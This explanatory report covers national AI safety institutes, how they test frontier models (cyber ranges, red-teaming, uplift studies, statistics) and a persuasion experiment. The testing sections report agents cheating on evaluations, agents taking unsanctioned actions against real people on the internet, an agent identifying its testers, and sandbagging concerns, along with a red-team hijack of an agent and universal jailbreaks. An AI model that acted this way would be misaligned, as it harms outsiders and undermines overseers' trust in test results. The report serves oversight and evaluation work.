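# National AI safety institutes and the case for a regional institute in Africa

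## What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, researches their risks and advises its government. The United Kingdom launched its institute in November 2023, the United States announced one the same month, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something close to one by October 2024: these three, the European Union, Singapore, France and Canada. The names vary, and some have changed. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one has dropped the word "safety". Except for the EU's office, these bodies cannot order companies to do anything. They rely on expertise and, where companies agree, early access to new models.

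The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) justifies the institute partly on the grounds that most testing of the most capable models in 2023 took place inside the companies that had built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Ministers also argued in the paper that only a government can run tests that bear on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

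### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a frontier model when the American company Anthropic released it in June 2024, but it no longer is.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with the US institute. The questions are "dual-use" because the same synthesis procedure might yield a useful material or a dangerous one. The test measures both how much a model knows and whether anything stops it from answering. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the company's own results for roughly 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best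 answered about 67% correctly. They also answered most of the questions that they had flagged as open to misuse.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as a filter that blocks requests for a nerve-agent recipe. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by testers to make a system fail or misbehave. For instance, they might present the nerve-agent request as a scene in a novel to see whether the filter lets it through. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model to the public. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK institute for a safety evaluation before release, and the US institute received the results.

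An open-weight model has trained parameters ("weights") that anyone can download. One example is Llama 2, which the American company Meta released in 2023. Testers with enough computing power can examine such a model without permission. But people who download it can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back. The British government included both open and access-controlled systems in its institute's scope from the start.

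### From Bletchley Park to the first wave

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, records that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October. The government launched it as a permanent body on 2 November, the second and final day of the AI Safety Summit it was hosting at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration had announced an American counterpart the day before, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency.

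The governments at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which linked the particular safety risks of AI to "frontier" systems. These were highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day, and some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The governments warned of harm from deliberate misuse and from unintended loss of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The first institutes focused on these risks.

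Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave". All three are part of government, employ mainly technical staff, focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy at large, and have no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues consider each of these traits useful. Being part of government probably helps an institute negotiate access with companies, since a company that refuses to cooperate voluntarily may be compelled to later. It can also give the institute access to sensitive information held by other agencies. A narrow focus and a small staff let an institute keep up with a fast-moving field and attract sought-after researchers. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the now standard method of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other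 as a safety technique. An institute that does not regulate also avoids much bureaucracy and political conflict.

These are inferences from three bodies that were each less than a year old when the paper was written, and nobody had measured the effects. The paper also gives opposing arguments. An agency that both tested and regulated might write technically sounder rules. An institute that depends on the goodwill of companies may grow too close to them, and its existence may make a government less willing to pass binding laws.

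### Three functions around one activity

Araujo and colleagues divide the work of first-wave institutes into research, standards and cooperation. Evaluation is part of all three. Nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from its design, so researchers study its risks by running it and observing what it does, and much of the institutes' research has gone into devising tests for this purpose. A test that others can repeat, with results that lead to agreed actions, is close to a standard. Common tests also help officials in different countries cooperate by giving them shared terms for comparing their findings.

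The institutes also do work other than testing. UK staff have explored "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting. The Japanese institute produced a table matching Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The UK institute also housed the secretariat of an international scientific report on advanced AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

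In practice, the institutes varied more than the scheme suggests. By October 2024 only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US had detailed plans and had shown some evidence of starting on them, while Japan had said that its institute would do no research and development and would draw on the methods of others. A body can therefore count as an AI safety institute without building frontier tests itself, which matters for any government that lacks the money or access that the UK and US have.

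The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that tests might fail to find the full extent of a model's capabilities or to show that safeguards work, and said its institute would not designate any system as "safe". According to Araujo and colleagues, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, went further, arguing that developers can game benchmarks and red-teaming exercises and that both methods cover bias and unfairness poorly. They added that examining a model in isolation gives little idea of its effects in the many settings where people will use it.

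Duplication is another problem. The existing institutes mostly run general tests that are not specific to their own countries, so each new institute of the same type probably adds less than the one before. Araujo and colleagues suggest that countries could specialise in the part of AI safety that suits them, or that neighbouring countries could share a regional institute, especially where many of them are small. They also point out that high-income countries had set up all the institutes that existed at the time.

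### One release, five organisations

Suppose a company finishes a frontier model that writes software and answers advanced chemistry questions, and plans to release it in six weeks.

An AI safety institute would ask the company for access to its unreleased model. If the company agreed, the institute's staff would spend the weeks before release testing whether the model helps a novice carry out a cyberattack or synthesise a dangerous substance, and trying to break its safeguards. They would report weaknesses to the company and brief ministers on what the model can do. The institute could not stop the company from releasing the model without fixing those weaknesses. The British founding paper states that the institute "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

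A regulator starts from what the law requires. The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, would want technical documentation, a summary of the training data, the company's own evaluations and reports of serious incidents. It could act against a company that failed to comply. The office also has a safety unit and plans to run its own evaluations, so it does the work of an institute as well as a regulator.

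Committees at a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization would write a standard for how anyone should run and report such tests, probably over several years, but would take no position on this model. The process is slow because it has to be open and inclusive. An institute can speed it up by supplying methods it has already tried, and the American institute could do so directly because it was part of NIST.

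Researchers in a university laboratory would most likely get access to the model when the public does, on release day. They would choose their own question, perhaps why the model gives worse answers in some languages, and publish what they found. They would have no duty to brief a minister and would normally have no classified information to test the model against. If the model were open-weight and they had enough computing power, they could examine it as closely as any safety institute could.

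A private evaluator might run almost the same tests as the institute in the same six weeks, but the company being evaluated chooses the private evaluator. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about the safety of AI systems still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on outside vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong for countries such as the UK, where a public institute also tests systems. The institute also needs a company's agreement to test its systems, but unlike a hired evaluator, it answers to the public and doesn't depend on the company for business.

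### New names and changed mandates

After Bletchley Park and the founding of the Japanese institute, the main dates were these:

- May 2024: as a second summit opened in Seoul, the American government published a strategic vision for its institute and a plan for a global network of institutes, in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The network started work that November.
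- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 25 June 2026: the science committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) uses yet another name, Center for AI Security and Innovation.
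- Autumn 2026: CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late September Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, which probably explains the choice. Most writing about the centre predates the change and calls it CAISI.

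The British renaming narrowed the stated mandate. At the launch in 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for evaluation. In February 2025 the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team working alongside the Home Office. Kyle maintained that the institute's work "won't change". That may be a fair description of most of its work, but the written remit had dropped bias and added criminal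 misuse. Loss of control remained in the remit. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament, in a statement that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected instead to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it read as a turn towards the use of frontier AI in defence.

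The change went further in Washington. According to Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the 2023 mandate included authenticating AI-generated content and reducing algorithmic discrimination. Neither appears in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. It also kept testing for national security risks, but only for "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It took on new tasks with a competitive purpose, which were to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

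Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the opposite view, that the core mission was continuing under a new name. The testing largely continued, so the second view is right about the centre's technical work. But it does not account for the instruction to resist foreign regulation, which gives other governments a reason to treat the centre as a representative of American interests as well as a scientific partner.

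Much of the 2024 description of the first wave still fits. The AI Security Institute presents itself as a research organisation that sits inside a British ministry and tests leading systems before public release, and the American centre remains a technical office without regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues expected that a second wave, perhaps led by France, might put innovation alongside safety, but the US then added "innovation" to the name of its first-wave body.

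The description of AI safety institutes as small expert bodies at a distance from politics has held up worst in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes a centre with no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. The claim about reporting lines rests on those two former officials alone, and the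 White House did not respond to specific questions. Some of the centre's joint work still comes out, such as DualChem, which Scale AI published.

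## How an institute tests a model before release

A pre-deployment test starts with a harm that worries a government. The institute's staff design a task around it that a model can pass or fail, then run the task enough times to trust the result. Outsiders can follow most of this process for "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the simulation and ran it in spring 2026 on two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI published both sets of results.

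### Choosing the risk and receiving the model

Specialists first decide which harm to test for, using what they know about how criminals, terrorists or hostile states operate. They then need to turn that harm into a claim precise enough to check. For The Last Ones, the claim is roughly that a model with a foothold inside a small company's network can take it over without human help. By late 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cyberattack, chemistry and biology, according to its own trends report.

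At this stage, an institute may be tempted to pick whatever is easiest to measure. AISI's early cyber tests adapted public "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began designing its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. An institute's choice of tests can also leave out entire risks, such as bias, which AISI's remit stopped covering in 2025, or the failure of safeguards in an African language.

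The developer then gives the institute access to the model under a voluntary agreement, often in a different form from the product that the public will use. Until the summer of 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's standard practice in cyber tests was to switch off the developer's classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) and give the model open internet access. If a filter blocked an attack, testers could not see whether the model was able to carry it out, and a determined attacker might find a way around the filter. Tests run this way measure what the model can do, but they give little information about what an ordinary customer could get from it.

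The developer may also still be changing the model. After the April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which did better on the same tests. A test result therefore applies only to the checkpoint and safeguards tested, and the company may release a different combination.

### Building the network

The AI Security Institute uses the term "cyber range" for a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses that experts build so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. The exercise starts with the attacker already inside the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one range, The Last Ones, in which the attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and involves mapping the network, exploiting weak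 machines, stealing login details, moving between machines and taking programs apart to see how they work.

AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours. Such figures help officials understand how hard a task is, but they are less certain than they appear. In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

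A capable model can fail a range because its builders described the task badly or broke one of its steps, and a weaker model can pass because they left a gap. AISI left such a gap in Zero Energy, a harder range whose results it published in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a router fault that let models pass off their connections as internal traffic, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had no login credentials, and AISI plans to correct the fault in later versions, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

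### Questions, agents, red teams and volunteers

The cheapest test is a question set, in which staff put hundreds of questions to the model and a program marks the answers. For Scale AI's DualChem set, experts wrote the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale also kept the questions private because, as its policy head told FedScoop, models learn widely distributed tests during training and then score well without being more capable. The result is a percentage that is easy to compare across models, but it measures knowledge, and a person who can answer questions about a synthesis may still fail to carry it out in a laboratory.

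Single questions can also mislead testers about safeguards. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit more often, but found no such pattern. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a request at first, then comply as the user rephrases it over a long conversation.

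Agent tasks, such as The Last Ones, test whether a model can act. Testers connect the model to a program that runs it in a loop. The model writes out its reasoning and a command, the program runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. In AISI's published set-up for The Last Ones, the agent works from Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard attack tools. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to process at once, the program condenses the earlier part.

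How well an agent does in a test depends partly on how many tokens the testers let it use. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making more progress with larger budgets when it reached that limit. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be moving. An agent that fails with a small budget may therefore succeed with a larger one.

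Red-teamers usually start by testing the system as users will get it, with its safeguards in place. In July 2025 specialists at the US centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. They had early access to study its design and attacked the system itself after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two flaws that in certain circumstances would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. The team at first thought the product's defences made the flaws useless, but then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Had the team stopped a little earlier, it would have reported the flaws as harmless, so when a red team finds nothing, it has shown only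 that those testers did not break the system in the time they had.

The remaining method is to study people. To measure "uplift", the help that a model adds to what a person could already do, researchers normally give one randomly chosen group the model and another only ordinary tools, and compare their work. AISI has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which *Science* published in December 2025, and a pilot study on how much AI raises workers' productivity. Studies of this kind come closest to showing whether a model makes a dangerous person more dangerous, which is what a minister is likely to ask. But they need recruitment and ethical review. The volunteers also differ from real attackers and cannot be asked to make a nerve agent, so researchers have to use a safer task and argue that it is similar enough. The Zero Energy test had no human element, and AISI did not measure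 how much the models could help a human attacker.

### Scoring The Last Ones

AISI scored The Last Ones by complete solutions and by the number of steps the agent finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

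AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May figures. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never completed Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

It would be easy to read the move from three successes to six as a doubling of ability. Yet chance plays a part in every attempt, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and one bad early choice can waste hours. Ten attempts are a small sample of all the attempts that the model might have made. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If a model succeeds in k of n attempts and p = k/n, the two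 ends of the interval are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

For the April result, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The numerator is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for 6 of 10 gives about 31% to 83%. A true success rate of 45% falls within both intervals.

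Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two results directly. If the checkpoints were equally good, Fisher's exact test shows that chance alone would split the nine successes in twenty attempts at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. Testers would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The newer checkpoint also completed a range that the older one had failed to complete, which gave AISI better grounds than the six successes for calling it stronger.

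The cost of running attempts is probably not what keeps these samples small. On Zero Energy, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, 84 attempts would cost about $14,000, far less than the salaries of the people who build a range. The Wilson interval, however, covers only chance variation between attempts on this one network. A model might do much better or worse on a network with different weaknesses, and researchers can find that out only by building more networks, not by running more attempts on this one.

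A small number of attempts is even less reliable for showing that a model cannot do a task. Zero successes in ten attempts gives an interval from 0 to about 28% for the success rate, and a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten attempts in roughly one test out of nine. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, which built an open set of cyber ranges for *AgentCyberRange* (2026), also found that results varied widely between runs of the same system.

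Testers have to check that an agent's successes are genuine before counting them. An agent cheats when it gets the score without doing the task, for example by finding an answer that the test's builders left accessible. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Staff therefore have to read what the agent did as well as the final score. One attempt can run to tens of millions of tokens, so AISI has written software that helps people search the transcripts. Another language model often marks free-text answers, and its mistakes affect the results. AISI has published a statistical method for checking how reliable these automated markers are.

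### Telling the developer and the public

The developer needs more detail than anyone else: the request that got past a filter, the commands the agent ran, and enough about the set-up to reproduce the problem. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities during its pre-deployment evaluations. OpenAI says its work with the British and American institutes has led to stronger safeguards in widely used products, though this is the company's account of its own repairs. A careful institute would test the repaired system again, since a fix for one attack may not stop a close variant. Time can run out at this stage too, because the institute cannot delay the release while it checks.

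The public usually gets only a summary of the results. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview give success rates, average steps, token budgets and a fairly frank list of weaknesses in the test. Institutes have good reasons to withhold more detail, since published questions end up in training data and criminals can use a working attack. But outsiders cannot check a result when they have seen neither the task nor the transcript, and sometimes they do not know that a test is under way. When a British minister announced in October 2026 that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not give the full list, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

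### Limits of the method

The most common limit on testing is time. An institute that sees a model only a few weeks before release doesn't have time to design a new test for it. The cyber range Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run on it lasted 42.6 hours, so if staff find a fault when they read the transcript, repeating the run takes almost two more days. Testing just before release is also too late to catch some risks when they first appear. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development, when a company may already be using a model internally.

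A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on an exercise in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this could behave well during testing and differently once customers use it. It could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. The OpenClaw exercise shows that an agent can gather clues that it is being tested, but not that Mythos Preview or any other model lowered its score because it recognised a test.

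A test also stops distinguishing between strong models once they pass nearly all of it. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. High success rates have already undermined one of AISI's main measures of progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. But AISI's task set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the cap. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

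Zero Energy simulates a company with three separate sections to its network and much stronger protection than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a route through it. They had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on first use. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. Building tests is therefore a running cost for a new institute, because a collection bought or borrowed at the start may be of little use for the strongest models within a year.

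The simulated targets also differed from real ones. The Last Ones had no human defenders and little defensive software, and the agent was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated protection on its machines, but still nobody was watching and responding. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

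These simplifications make an attack easier than it would be outside the test. Other conditions make it harder, since the model runs in a simple agent program on a limited budget, with no human expert to steer it. AISI calls the Zero Energy results a floor for what the models can do, which is fair for this network but not for a company with a competent security team. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a related objection from sceptics, who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. The sceptics are right that a high score does not predict disaster on release day. Their example is weaker evidence that the models lack the ability, because released models have safeguards that testers often remove.

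### Containing the agents under test

During AISI's cyber test runs in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. A new laboratory should therefore protect both its other systems and the outside world from the agents it tests. A sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run an agent, can protect the laboratory's other systems but still leave outsiders exposed if the agent has free use of the internet.

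AISI drew three lessons. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, whereas it used to be the default in cyber work, and they limit which parts of the internet an agent can reach. Monitoring has to take place during the evaluation and be able to block an action, since a general security alarm may go off only after the damage is done. Test designers should assume that a capable agent may go beyond its instructions, and should check that the task can be solved by the intended route, because an agent facing an apparently impossible task may look for unwanted routes.

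These changes took considerable effort even for an experienced body. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority. It ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off.

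A new laboratory could reasonably start with its question sets and low-risk tasks, and wait to run cyber agents until it has an isolated network, live monitoring and a staff member with the authority to stop a run. It also needs to look for security flaws in its own platform. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to search a staging copy of its research platform for set-up errors, and found and fixed several real ones. Some official guidance now exists, including the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*.

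### What a government can conclude

A test is most informative when the model succeeds. After the tests on The Last Ones range, British ministers knew that at least one model could carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network by itself, which no model had done before. They still did not know how often it would succeed elsewhere, and had no firm basis for ranking the two checkpoints by their scores on the range.

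Larger gaps between models' results support firmer conclusions. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two newer models' success rates start at about 76% and 74%, respectively. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference from the older model, although the comparison covers only one network.

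A government learns much less when a model fails a task than when it completes one. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had too few tokens, a poorly designed agent program or a broken task. Testing a model without its safeguards also can't show how well those safeguards will hold after release, or whether anyone will try to misuse the model. Assessing the safeguards requires red-teaming the finished product, and assessing the likelihood of misuse requires intelligence about actual attackers.

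The NCSC's response to Zero Energy is a good example of a government agency drawing proportionate conclusions from a test. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Help Net Security reports that he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also cited AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and expected open models to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

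## Research, standards and advice to governments

A pre-deployment test covers one model, and its result becomes less useful when the next model comes out. Laws and budgets last longer, so governments planning them need to know how quickly AI is improving and how it affects the people who use it. They also need testing methods that companies can follow without an institute's help. Research, standards and advice are meant to meet those needs, but outsiders can rarely link this work to a particular decision.

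### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of model tests, on 18 December 2025. Until then it had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report does not name models or developers. Staff usually ran each task ten times per model and plotted the best score so far against release dates. The plots show the direction of the field without ranking companies.

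Some of the steepest gains were in computer work. The best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, it rose from under 9% to about 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete a cyber task normally requiring ten years of experience.

In biology and chemistry, AISI compared models with experts who had doctorates or similar experience. On a private set of open-ended biology questions, the experts scored 38% and the best models roughly 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%.

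AISI also measured uplift by having people without a scientific background try to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probability, so if 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, about 54 in 100 would succeed with the model, not 94. People who write a feasible protocol may still fail to carry it out, although AISI reports that novices with a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies.

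AISI's red-teamers found a "universal jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. It took them 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The arithmetic is right, but the figure is based on only two systems and on requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily. AISI also found that simple, widely available attacks worked on some other recent models, and that more capable models were hardly any more resistant than weaker ones. The press release mentions that protection varies between companies, but a minister who remembered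 only the 40-fold figure could conclude that safeguards improve as models become more capable.

Several findings were out of date within months. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling at least every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. It had also described models as struggling with realistic multi-stage attacks, but in April Mythos Preview completed one such attack, The Last Ones. The trends report put open-source models 4 to 8 months behind closed ones on general measures. According to its home page, AISI later compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks and found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

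The press release also stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That stopped being true in July 2026, when agents in AISI's cyber tests acted against real people. The incident does not contradict two narrower findings. AISI had seen no model copy itself to other computers without being prompted, although the best success rate on 11 simplified self-replication tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60%. It had also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly.

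The trends report also covers everyday use of AI. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. But those people were looking for information, and a campaign could instruct the same chatbots to persuade them.

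### An experiment on persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or AISI, and AISI supported the study. They posted a first version in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. The four experiments involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and the team registered its plans before collecting the data.

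In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. They rated the position again after the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes for those in the persuasion groups. The researchers measured how far these participants' agreement exceeded that of the control group, after adjusting for initial ratings.

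The team sought out people who might beat the AI. It held a tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth back. It also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

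| Human persuaders | Number | Shift beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 95% intervals around AI's leads extend about 1.5 points either side, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. The returning debaters were coached for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then did only 1.0 point better than before, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

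The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from -1.7 to 1.6.

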